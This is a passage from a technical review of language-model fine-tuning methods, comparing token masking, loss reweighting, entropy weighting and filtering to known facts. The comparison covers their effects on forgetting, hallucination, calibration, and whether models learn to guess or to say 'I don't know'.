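Wu, Tam and colleagues reply that the size of the weight change can't be the whole explanation. When they used other standard techniques to hold the change to between 0.54 and 0.75, the models still lost between 3.5% and 11.15% on the other tasks. The model trained on its own correct answers had a weight change of 6.53 and lost nothing. When the trained task was MATH, masking also brought somewhat larger gains, from 31.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 28.1% to 30.3% for Gemma, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered both scores. Masked training can evidently improve a skill that a model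 already has, but these tests contain little new material, so they provide little evidence about whether it can teach a model anything new.

### Giving hard tokens less weight

Some methods keep every token in training but give the hard ones less weight. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently assigns it.

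Their argument for multiplying the loss by *p* compares fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 when the model's answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. If the model produces the reference with probability *p*, the average update is *p* × ∇log *p*, where ∇log *p* is the direction that raises log *p* fastest. The update in ordinary fine-tuning is ∇log *p*, which is larger by a factor of 1/*p*. Multiplying the loss by *p* cancels this factor, which is 500 for "Hubbard".

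Since *p* × ∇log *p* equals ∇*p*, the result is the same as training on the probability itself instead of its logarithm. Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, give a general formula for how hard any such objective *f*(*p*) pushes the raw score of the correct token:

push = −*f* ′(*p*) × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For the ordinary loss, −log *p*, this is 1 − *p*. For −*p* it is *p*(1 − *p*).

| Probability of the correct token | Ordinary loss | Training on the probability | Mask below 0.4 |
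|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

The ordinary loss pushes the improbable token ten times as hard as the probable one. Training on the probability instead pushes the improbable token about a ninth as hard as the probable one, and it nearly masks a token whose probability is 0.01.

The gains on mathematics can be large. Wu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on 100,000 worked problems. Its average score over five tests rose from 15.92% to 18.01% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.58% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Li and colleagues got similar results with the same model. In their tests, a hard mask on tokens with a probability below 0.2 scored 32.04%, and the soft rule scored 32.75%.

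Li and colleagues explain when training on the probability works by measuring how well a model predicts the training text beforehand. The average token probability was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning, and only 0.01 for puzzles based on lettering drawn with keyboard characters. Ordinary fine-tuning and training on the probability gave nearly equal results in medicine. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer 35.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and never after training on the probability. Training on the probability also made its answers less similar to the right ones than they were before training, lowering a similarity score from 44.92 to 10.15.

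Strong models don't always benefit either. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* reports that Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average mathematics score from 68.3% to 63.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 69.4%. Li and colleagues also warn that predicted probability is a poor guide to ability when a model hallucinates confidently.

### Telling disagreement from uncertainty

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* uses entropy to distinguish hard tokens where the model is unsure from those where it confidently predicts a different token. It calls the second kind confident conflicts. In a pilot experiment, masking only tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated forgetting.

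The full method multiplies each token's loss by a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = entropy over the 20 likeliest tokens / log 20

The weight is 1 when those 20 tokens are equally likely and approaches 0 as one becomes far more likely than the rest. Fine-tuned with this weight, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 69.3% on mathematics, level with ordinary fine-tuning. Its average on general tests fell from 81.1% to 80.1%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 76.5%.

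A hard mask on the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy did worse. It prevented forgetting, but the mathematics score was 65.60%, below that of the untuned model. A model is usually correct about the tokens it predicts confidently, and training on those barely changes it. The loss of accuracy therefore probably comes from masking the few tokens where the model was confident but the text differed from its prediction, since some of those corrections were evidently worth learning.

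For facts, the entropy weight has the same drawback as error norm truncation. "Hubbard" keeps most of its weight if the model is uncertain, but almost none if the model confidently predicts Cass County. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* acknowledges that the method makes outdated facts harder to correct and may preserve confident hallucinations. Under the definition of honesty used here, a model that answers "Cass County" because it believes this is honest but wrong. In such cases, the method gives up truthfulness even though honesty was not at risk.

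Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, do nearly the reverse by masking the tokens with the highest entropy, along with those where the model's predictions have moved furthest from the original model's. They want to keep the model's answers varied before reinforcement learning, and they argue that imitation at uncertain positions makes the answers less varied. Qwen3-4B trained this way on 3,000 mathematics problems solved 41.7% of test problems on a single attempt, compared with 41.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. With 32 attempts, it solved 68.4%, compared with 63.3%.

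The method's results also depend on penalties for changes in the predictions at masked positions. Without those penalties, the averages are 39.4% and 62.5%, both below ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues added the penalties because masking alone did not stop these predictions from changing. Training on the other tokens still lowered the entropy at masked positions and moved the predictions there further from the original model's.

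### What happens to a new fact

Mathematics and programming draw on skills that a model already partly has, whereas Ada Brown's birthplace is new to it. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar case in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They fine-tuned two models on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, whom no model could have known, and then gave the models multiple-choice questions about those authors. For each method, they used the version that learned the facts about the authors best. The table gives accuracy on those questions and the average change, in percentage points, on four general tests.

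| Method | Qwen3-4B: authors | Qwen3-4B: other tests | Llama 3 8B: authors | Llama 3 8B: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Selective Token Masking | 53.8% | +0.6 | 50.8% | −3.4 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 55.8% | −1.1 | 58.8% | −4.2 |
| More weight on easy examples | 77.5% | −8.0 | 76.0% | −12.2 |
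| Smaller steps on hard batches | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The masked models learned essentially nothing about the authors. Models trained with Dynamic Fine-Tuning learned little more, as expected from the method's small updates on improbable tokens. Sanyal and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to easy examples, allowed models to learn most of the facts but did little to prevent forgetting.

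The last row is FINCH, Prashant and colleagues' own method. It keeps every token in the loss and takes smaller steps on harder batches by making the learning rate proportional to 1/√loss. The models learned about the authors as well as with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot far less. This weakens the case for masking facts to prevent forgetting, because a developer can apparently get the same protection while still teaching the model those facts.

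Prashant and colleagues also compared FINCH with ordinary fine-tuning on truthfulness. Ordinary fine-tuning on facts about the authors lowered Qwen3-4B's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 13.9 points, while FINCH lowered it by 2.6. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented content, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score by 9.8 points and FINCH raised it by 3.3. So a model can learn many unfamiliar facts with only a small loss of truthfulness on other subjects, though neither test measures how it responds to questions about an author who is not in its training data.

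### What a mask leaves in the Ada Brown sentence

Masking "Hubbard" and "1931" removes 79% of the loss in "Ada Brown was born in Hubbard County in 1931". Of the seven remaining tokens, "born" gets the largest push (0.50), followed by the "in" before the year (0.40) and "County" (0.30). The model therefore gets most of its remaining practice in starting a claim about a birth, introducing a date, and completing a county's name, and none in choosing the right county or year.

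Training also raises the probability of the answer's first word, "Ada", above 0.90. Because probabilities add up to 1, this lowers the probability of other words, including "I", which would have begun "I don't know".

The masked fact also stays in the context for every later token. If the response went on "She left Hubbard at eighteen", the second "Hubbard" would probably be easy, since the model can copy it from the line above, so it would stay in the loss. The model would then be trained to elaborate on a birthplace that it never learned to produce. In use, it has to generate a county itself, and its training in elaboration applies to a wrong county as well as a right one.

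Two predictions follow. They are inferences from how the training works, and no experiment has established them.

Masking hard tokens may help preserve a model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right, and likewise for other probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that models are generally well calibrated on the next token after pretraining and that later training damages this calibration. If a person's birthplace is masked, fine-tuning doesn't directly train the model to predict it, so the model's uncertainty there should largely survive. Someone with access to the probabilities would see them spread over many counties, and asking the question several times would produce several answers.

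The discouraging prediction is that the model will make assertions more readily, whether or not it knows the fact, because training with the mask still teaches it to begin a flat assertion. The example contains no sentence such as "I don't know where Ada Brown was born".

Both predictions can be true at once. The model would then be uncertain when it chooses the county, but the finished sentence would not show this uncertainty. That is a failure of honesty, even though the mask did not harm what the model "knows". Removing the whole claim from training would stop the model from practicing the assertion, but it also wouldn't teach the model to say that it lacks the fact.

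The evidence only partly supports the hopeful prediction. Liu and colleagues found that entropy falls at masked positions, so a model can become more certain about tokens even when they are masked. But they masked different tokens than Selective Token Masking does, and they used mathematical text. Selective Token Masking also changes the weights very little, so the drop in entropy may be smaller there. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that in ordinary fine-tuning, the probability a model gives its own output rises for most outputs, whether or not their quality improves.

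Wu, Tam and colleagues also tested whether training made a model's answers less diverse. They had Llama answer 100 mathematics questions four times each, before and after training on MBPP, and scored how much the four answers overlapped. The overlap was 20.5 before training, 40.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.8 after masking. It doubled with masking even though the masked model had lost nothing on the other tasks and had used the smallest learning rate. The researchers reasonably conclude that masking reduces diversity no more than ordinary training does. But either kind of training would make it harder to detect a guess by looking for disagreement between repeated answers.

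The experiments on Selective Token Masking, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, probability-based objectives and the two entropy methods described here measured task scores and, in several cases, forgetting, but not honesty. Wu, Tam and colleagues also measured diversity and the refusal of harmful requests. Prashant and colleagues came closest to measuring honesty when they compared FINCH with ordinary fine-tuning on truthfulness, the detection of invented content, and calibration.

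Nobody appears to have published a direct test, though one would not be difficult. A researcher could fine-tune three copies of one model on the same biographies, one in the ordinary way, one with the hard tokens masked and one with the hard claims removed. The researcher would then ask each copy about people it had never encountered, count its false answers and admissions of ignorance, and compare those counts with the probabilities it assigns at the point where it names the county.

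### Treating factual tokens separately

Masking tokens by probability doesn't distinguish a birthplace from an unusual adjective. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) therefore marks the facts first. A program splits each training response into minimal factual statements and gives every sentence a risk score, which is higher the less well supported the sentence is. A sentence that depends on an earlier one with a higher score takes that higher score.

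PRISM masks the risky facts and adds a penalty on some of their tokens. The penalty is based on −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability for the token. It grows as *p* rises, so training pushes *p* down. It applies only when the risky token is already the model's first choice and would remain so afterwards, so "Hubbard", with a probability of 0.002, would never trigger it. The penalty targets doubtful statements that the model finds easy, which small-loss selection would keep.

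Masking alone did not help. On Qwen3-4B, the average of three factual tests was 74.01 after ordinary fine-tuning, 73.84 with only the risky facts masked, 74.33 with only the penalty and 74.49 with both. Differences this small may be noise. Using both produced larger gains on Qwen3-8B, which rose from 72.98 to 75.73, and on Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 71.47 to 72.91.

These scores are weak evidence of the model's knowledge or candour. In two of the three tests, the prompt included five retrieved passages, so the model could find the answer without remembering it. The third checks whether a text follows from its source. A model that had stopped learning facts could do well on all three tests, and none of them rewards a model for saying that it doesn't know.

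A masking rule drops tokens to which the model assigns low probability, but a developer could instead use that low probability to decide where the model should admit ignorance. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) takes this approach, using the untuned model's confidence to select questions it is unsure of and fine-tuning it to abstain on them. Across six models, the paper found no detectable difference between this method and one that needs labels showing which answers were correct. Training on the same hard questions without abstention did not reduce invented answers. The method still fails when the model is confidently wrong, because it selects only questions on which confidence is low.

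## Fine-tuning only on facts the model already knows

The main honesty argument for dropping unfamiliar facts is that a model trained to answer questions beyond its knowledge may learn to guess. Several experiments since 2024 have tested this by sorting facts by whether a model knew them before fine-tuning, then leaving some out. They all found that learning new facts can do damage, but most measured damage to what the model already knew rather than whether it had learned to guess.

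### The guessing conjecture

Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, considers a model that learns by imitating a person who knows more than it does. Suppose a biographer looks up Ada Brown in a register and writes that she was born in Hubbard County. The model sees the sentence but never the register. To imitate such sentences, it has to fill in the missing information with a guess and then write as confidently as the biographer did. Gao expresses this with a standard formula:

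P(*x*) = Σₕ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*)

Here *x* is the text and *h* is the information that only the writer had. Sampling *x* from the left-hand side is equivalent to sampling an *h* according to the model's probabilities, then writing as if the model had seen that *h*. If the model gives Cass County a 15% chance and Hubbard County 10%, it will name Cass 15% of the time and Hubbard 10%, always in the same flat tone. Gao stresses that this failure is silent, because nothing in the text marks the county as a guess.

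Schulman (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk at Berkeley, argued that imitation alone can't prevent hallucination and that training with rewards can help. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, raised the same worry while asking why rewards work better than demonstrations. Applied to fine-tuning, the conjecture has four premises:

1. Some training responses state facts that the model doesn't know.
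2. The model can lower its loss on such a response either by memorising the fact or by making plausible answers of the right kind more probable.
3. Training strengthens the general tendency to give a plausible answer, as well as teaching the particular fact.
4. This tendency carries over to other questions that the model can't answer.

The first premise is almost certainly true of any large set of human-written responses. The second follows from how the loss works, since a model that was equally likely to name a state or a county can lower its loss just by learning that the answers are counties. Only experiments can settle the other two. The most direct evidence would be a model that admitted ignorance before training on unfamiliar examples and made up answers afterward.

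### Grading what a model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They took their questions from a public database of facts, and the training questions covered 12 kinds of relation, such as where a place is.

To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question using ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer made by choosing the most likely token at each step, and 16 answers sampled at random from the model's probabilities. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four grades.

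| Grade | Likeliest-token answers | Random answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known | Always right | – | 24% | Founder of Science of Mind: Ernest Holmes |
| Half-known | Sometimes right | – | 23% | Capital of Toledo District: Punta Gorda |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | Scott McGrew's work: journalist |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Location of Benedict: Hubbard County |

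A training example that states an unknown fact is an unfamiliar example. The grades aren't calculated from the loss, but they should follow it fairly closely, because a model that gives the right answer under every prompt must give that answer a high probability.

Using ten prompts made the grading more reliable. With fewer prompts, the "unknown" group contained more facts the model could answer after fine-tuning. Asking the model whether the correct answer was true identified unknown facts even less well. A developer who measures the loss once, with a single wording of the question, probably misclassifies some facts in the same way.

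Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested the fine-tuned models on separate questions, which a model could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining, and used accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. Most wrong answers were to questions the model couldn't have answered anyway, but drops in accuracy were mainly on facts it had known before fine-tuning.

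### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from a training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the model had learned the whole training set, and including the unknown examples greatly reduced its accuracy. The more of them a set contained, the worse the model did compared with one trained on the same set without them.

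A straight line describes the relation fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the number of known examples the model currently answers correctly, divided by the size of the whole training set. *U* is the same fraction for unfamiliar examples. Suppose half the training set is known and half is unfamiliar. If the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unfamiliar half early in training, *K* is 0.45 and *U* is 0.05, and the line predicts an accuracy of 39.8%. Once the model has learned every example, *K* and *U* are both 0.5, and the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%. The predicted accuracy is 44.2% if a training set of the same size contains only known examples and the model has learned them all.

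The line is only an approximation, and its predictions for the half-and-half set are two to three points too low. Gekhman and colleagues measured 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 epochs, so the predicted drop is about right. Longer training changes other things too, so establishing a cause requires the comparison with the filtered sets rather than a fitted line. Without the unfamiliar examples, training for 50 epochs did hardly any harm.

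The harm also extended to kinds of questions that were not in the training data. For seven of these, the fitted line was 36.2 + 3.2 × *K* − 3.0 × *U*. Learning the locations of unknown places can therefore make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues read this as a sign that the model has learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge, as the conjecture predicts, but general damage to the model's memory would produce the same pattern.

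### Why the best-known facts are not enough

If unknown facts do harm, the most cautious rule would be to train only on the best-known ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on one grade at a time, and on a mix of grades in their natural proportions. The table shows accuracy on each grade of test question at the best stopping point. The last column shows overall accuracy after 50 epochs.

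| Training examples | All questions | Best-known | Half-known | Weakly known | Unknown | All, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known only | 40.5% | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Half-known only | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known only | 39.2% | 95.0% | 59.2% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 25.8% |
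| Natural mix | 43.5% | 98.0% | 67.6% | 14.1% | 1.8% | 41.8% |

A model trained on half-known facts scored nearly ten points higher on half-known questions than one trained on the best-known facts, and only 0.3 points lower on the best-known questions. A plausible reason is that the model already retrieves the best-known facts however the question is worded, so practising on them doesn't help it retrieve facts that it produces only some of the time. Swayamdipta and colleagues likewise found that classifiers learned more from ambiguous examples than from easy ones.

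The results for the natural mix fit the cautious rule even less well. Over a third of its facts are unknown to the model, yet at the best stopping point it nearly matched the half-known set. For this model, training on the unfiltered mix gave higher overall accuracy than training on the best-known facts alone, even after 50 epochs.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a similar drawback in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a much smaller model than most chatbots use. Before fine-tuning, the model could answer about 15% of questions about facts it knew weakly. That fell to 4 to 5% after training on best-known facts alone, but only to about 14% after training on an equal mix of best-known and unknown facts. The researchers suggest that practice on firmly stored facts makes a model worse at retrieving weakly stored ones. If so, training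 a model only on easy facts can stop it from recalling harder ones that it could recall before.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) appear to have found the opposite in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They collected questions with the answers "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and split them into two halves, one about popular subjects and one about obscure ones. They then tested the fine-tuned models on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones, even though both halves were true and contained the same answers. The advantage of the popular half was largest on less popular test questions, so a closer match between the training and test data can't explain it.

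They also ranked multiple-choice history questions by the untuned model's loss, which makes this a direct test of small-loss selection. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the most familiar questions, 58.8% after training on all of them, and 55.6% after training on the least familiar.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. Best-known and half-known facts together make up 47% of Gekhman and colleagues' data, so a "popular half" probably contains many facts they would have graded half-known. Dropping the least-known facts can help, but keeping only the best-known ones removes useful training examples. A fixed cutoff may easily fall in the wrong place. The perplexity threshold of 2.5, for instance, would probably remove many half-known answers.

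### Forgetting as the explanation

Kaplan and colleagues tried to explain why fine-tuning on unknown facts does harm. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so it is a form of forgetting. In their main experiment, they trained the small Qwen model on 8,000 best-known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other best-known facts.

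Accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78.0% as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion weights, showed the same pattern, ending at about 85% with the unknown facts and at 95 to 97% without them.

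Such a drop could come from a learned habit of guessing, a shortage of storage space, or interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs facts about similar things. To tell these explanations apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented up to a million places and assigned each a real country. Some places had name-like identifiers such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of "Bergamo" and "Pasadena", while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible answers and the training procedure were the same for both.

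Teaching the model the countries of a million invented places with realistic names, such as Bergadena, lowered its accuracy on real places it already knew by 39 points. Using a million random identifiers instead, such as Loc_fcfb46ee, lowered it by no more than 4. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Neither a general habit of guessing nor a shortage of space would explain this difference. A habit of guessing should develop equally in both cases, because the model knew none of these countries before training, and a shortage of space should depend on how many facts the model learns, whatever the places are called.

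With 10,000 new facts, forgetting was 10.3 points for invented places with realistic names, 7.2 when random material replaced one token of each name, 3.8 when it replaced two, and 2.1 for fully random identifiers. Forgetting was greater when the untuned model's internal representations of the invented names more closely resembled those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which a fact links the representation of its subject, called the key, to an answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of "Greece" for that key, and also for any key that resembles it:

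change in the score of "Greece" for Milan = step size × push towards "Greece" × overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan

If enough such changes add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy" and the model gives the wrong country for Milan. In the theory, the risk grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact, so halving the overlap would allow four times as many new facts at the same risk.

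For a fixed number of facts, the theory correctly ranks which kinds cause more forgetting, but it predicts the amounts poorly. In the model's last layer, the average similarity to real cities was 0.71 for name-like places and 0.45 for random identifiers (1 means the same direction). If these were the overlaps in the theory, a million random identifiers would be about 40 times as harmful as 10,000 name-like places, but they caused less than half as much forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and the overlap that matters is evidently more specific than this similarity measure.

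The experiment rules out a general habit of guessing, but the model could still be learning to guess when a question contains something that looks like an ordinary place name and not when it contains a code-like identifier. Some measurements inside the model support interference. By the end of training, the representations of held-out places had moved about 11% from their original direction when the model learned name-like places, and only about 5% when it learned random identifiers.

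### Overwriting the fact or ignoring the name

Other experiments have produced conflicting evidence about what goes wrong inside the model. The relevant parts are attention and the feed-forward layers. Attention carries information between positions in the text, for example from the name in a question to the place where the answer begins. The feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to store many of the facts.

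Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a very small model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on people it had never encountered. Within a few hundred training steps, it lost much of what it knew about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Fine-tuning on people it already knew did not cause this loss. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network without attention reproduced the main results. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that new facts corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers.

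They also found that the model made overconfident predictions about people it didn't know as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, before any fine-tuning. Leaving unfamiliar examples out of fine-tuning can't remove a tendency that comes from pretraining.

Ghosal and colleagues describe a different failure, closer to the guessing conjecture. In their simplified mathematical model, an answer can draw on the subject of the question or on the type of question. If the stored fact points to the answer more strongly than the question type does, a training step increases attention to the subject. If the fact is stored weakly, the step shifts attention to the question type, for every subject asked about in that type of question. After many such steps, a language model asked for someone's occupation may give a typical one whoever the person is, even though the correct fact is still in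 its weights.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found signs of this in larger models. They gave a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about their birth years, death years, university subjects and universities. When they replaced the known birth years in the training set with unknown ones, accuracy on other people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%. The model's attention to people's names fell along with accuracy. Penalising changes in the output of the attention layers reduced the loss of accuracy on birth years and other affected facts, which suggests that these changes partly cause it.

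The damage also spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. This is consistent with a narrow habit tied to the form of a question, but also with interference, since similar wording produces similar representations.

Kaplan and colleagues' results point towards overwriting. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, the model learned the new facts and forgot old ones almost exactly as in ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained only the attention layers, it learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones. But training the feed-forward layers changes the inputs to later attention layers, so attention patterns may change even when attention weights don't. Both failures may well occur in the same model.

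Studies also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents the harm. Gekhman and colleagues saw little harm if they stopped early, but Dang and colleagues found that accuracy on the affected type of fact had fallen by about half after a single epoch. The make-up of the training sets may partly explain the difference. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, even a few unknown facts did severe damage when the training set contained no known facts of the same type, but much less when it contained some. This can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of best-known questions correctly after early-stopped training on unknown facts alone. Until the difference is explained, it is doubtful that early stopping is enough when every answer of some type in the training set is new.

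### Protecting old facts while learning new ones

If forgetting causes the damage, a developer can try to prevent it without leaving facts out. Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation. They train the model for one epoch on known facts, freeze a copy of it as a "teacher", and then continue training on known and unknown facts together with an added penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + divergence from the teacher's predictions

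The divergence, again Kullback–Leibler, measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token have moved from the teacher's. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but training penalizes it for changing its other predictions along the way.

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary, without unknown facts | – | 95.8% |
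| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

With self-distillation, accuracy on old facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights was much less effective, leaving accuracy on old facts between 80% and 83%. The protection seems to come from preserving the balance between likely answers. In a related test, applying the distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection.

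Self-distillation also helped on ordinary instruction-following data, where the facts are scattered through the responses. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. However, the test had only 229 questions. Accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning also ended just 2.6 points below where it had started, so the problem may be fairly mild in everyday fine-tuning.

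The order of the examples can also protect old facts. Dang and colleagues trained on unknown facts first and known facts last, with the known facts making up 20% of the data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and was higher than when they shuffled the same examples together. Ending with known facts helped even with types of fact that weren't among them, so it must do more than refresh particular memories. Self-paced learning does the reverse and starts with easy examples. Zucchet and colleagues mixed old biographies in with the new ones, but this only partly prevented the loss of old facts.

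These methods, along with Prashant and colleagues' FINCH, which takes smaller steps on hard batches, weaken the case for leaving new facts out of the training data. Filtering is still simpler, and a developer who doesn't need the new facts loses little by it, as long as the half-known ones stay in.

Fine-tuning only on known facts can keep a model truthful without making it more honest. Suppose fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts has overwritten the fact that Milan is in Italy, and the model now answers "Greece". The model has become less truthful but not necessarily less honest, because its answer may match what it now takes to be true. Leaving out the unfamiliar examples would have prevented this error by preserving what the model knew, but it wouldn't have made the model more candid about what it doesn't know.

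In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the model trained only on best-known facts and the model trained only on unknown facts each answered 0.6% of unknown questions correctly. Neither training set contained an example of declining to answer, so nearly all the other responses were presumably false. If a model guesses on every question it can't answer, you can't tell from its accuracy whether unfamiliar examples have made it more willing to guess. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know", which teaches the model an alternative to guessing, as filtering out unknown facts does not.

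## Whether leaving out unknown answers teaches a model to admit ignorance

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model can't answer a question, its response will resemble those in its unfamiliar training examples. The model will guess if those examples gave confident answers, and will say "I don't know" if that was the response they gave. On this account, leaving out the unfamiliar examples avoids training the model to guess but doesn't train it to admit ignorance.

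### What a model falls back on

As the guessing conjecture assumes, a model can lower its loss on unfamiliar examples by learning what their answers usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

blind guess = the distribution *P* that minimises Σ loss(*P*, *y*ᵢ)

The *y*ᵢ are the responses in the unfamiliar examples, and *P* does not depend on the question. With the ordinary loss, the best *P* gives each response a probability equal to its frequency among those examples. If 5% of the unfamiliar birthplace questions have the answer "Cass County", the blind guess gives Cass County a probability of 0.05. The hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model's predictions move towards this distribution as test questions become less familiar.

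To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on two training sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to unfamiliar questions were only B or C, in equal numbers. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model spread its probability over all four letters, while the second moved towards an even split between B and C.

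They also used TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they sampled 12 answers from the untuned model and counted the wrong ones. They then trained three models on the same questions with different responses.

| Familiar training questions | Unfamiliar training questions | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
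|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct answer | More wrong answers |
| Correct answer | "I don't know" | More "I don't know" |
| Correct answer or "I don't know", at random | Correct answer or "I don't know", at random | No change in how often it said "I don't know" |

The second and third training sets contained equal numbers of "I don't know" responses, but the third model learned the phrase without learning when to use it. It sometimes declined questions it could have answered and guessed at ones it couldn't. Counting how often a model says "I don't know" therefore doesn't measure its honesty.

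None of the three training sets left out the unfamiliar examples, so the effect of leaving them out can only be inferred. Without them, the model has no blind guess to learn and must rely on habits from pretraining or from the remaining examples. In a question-and-answer set filtered to known facts, every remaining example pairs a question with an answer, so none shows an admission of ignorance.

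Training only on answerable questions may even weaken a model's existing habit of admitting ignorance. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) trained models to judge whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question. When they then fine-tuned such models on ordinary questions, all of which had supporting passages, the models often lost the ability to reject unanswerable ones. The questions relied on a supplied text rather than the model's memory, but small-loss selection also tends to leave only questions the model can answer.

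### Relabelling compared with dropping

Gekhman and colleagues compared both treatments on the same model, PaLM 2-S. In a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, they replaced every unknown answer with "I don't know". The model trained on this set was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, compared with 43.0% for the model trained on the original answers. Because it answered only 58.7% of the questions, the table gives both results as shares of all test questions.

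| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original answers, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, relabelling removed about five wrong answers for each right answer it cost. After 50 epochs it removed about nine.

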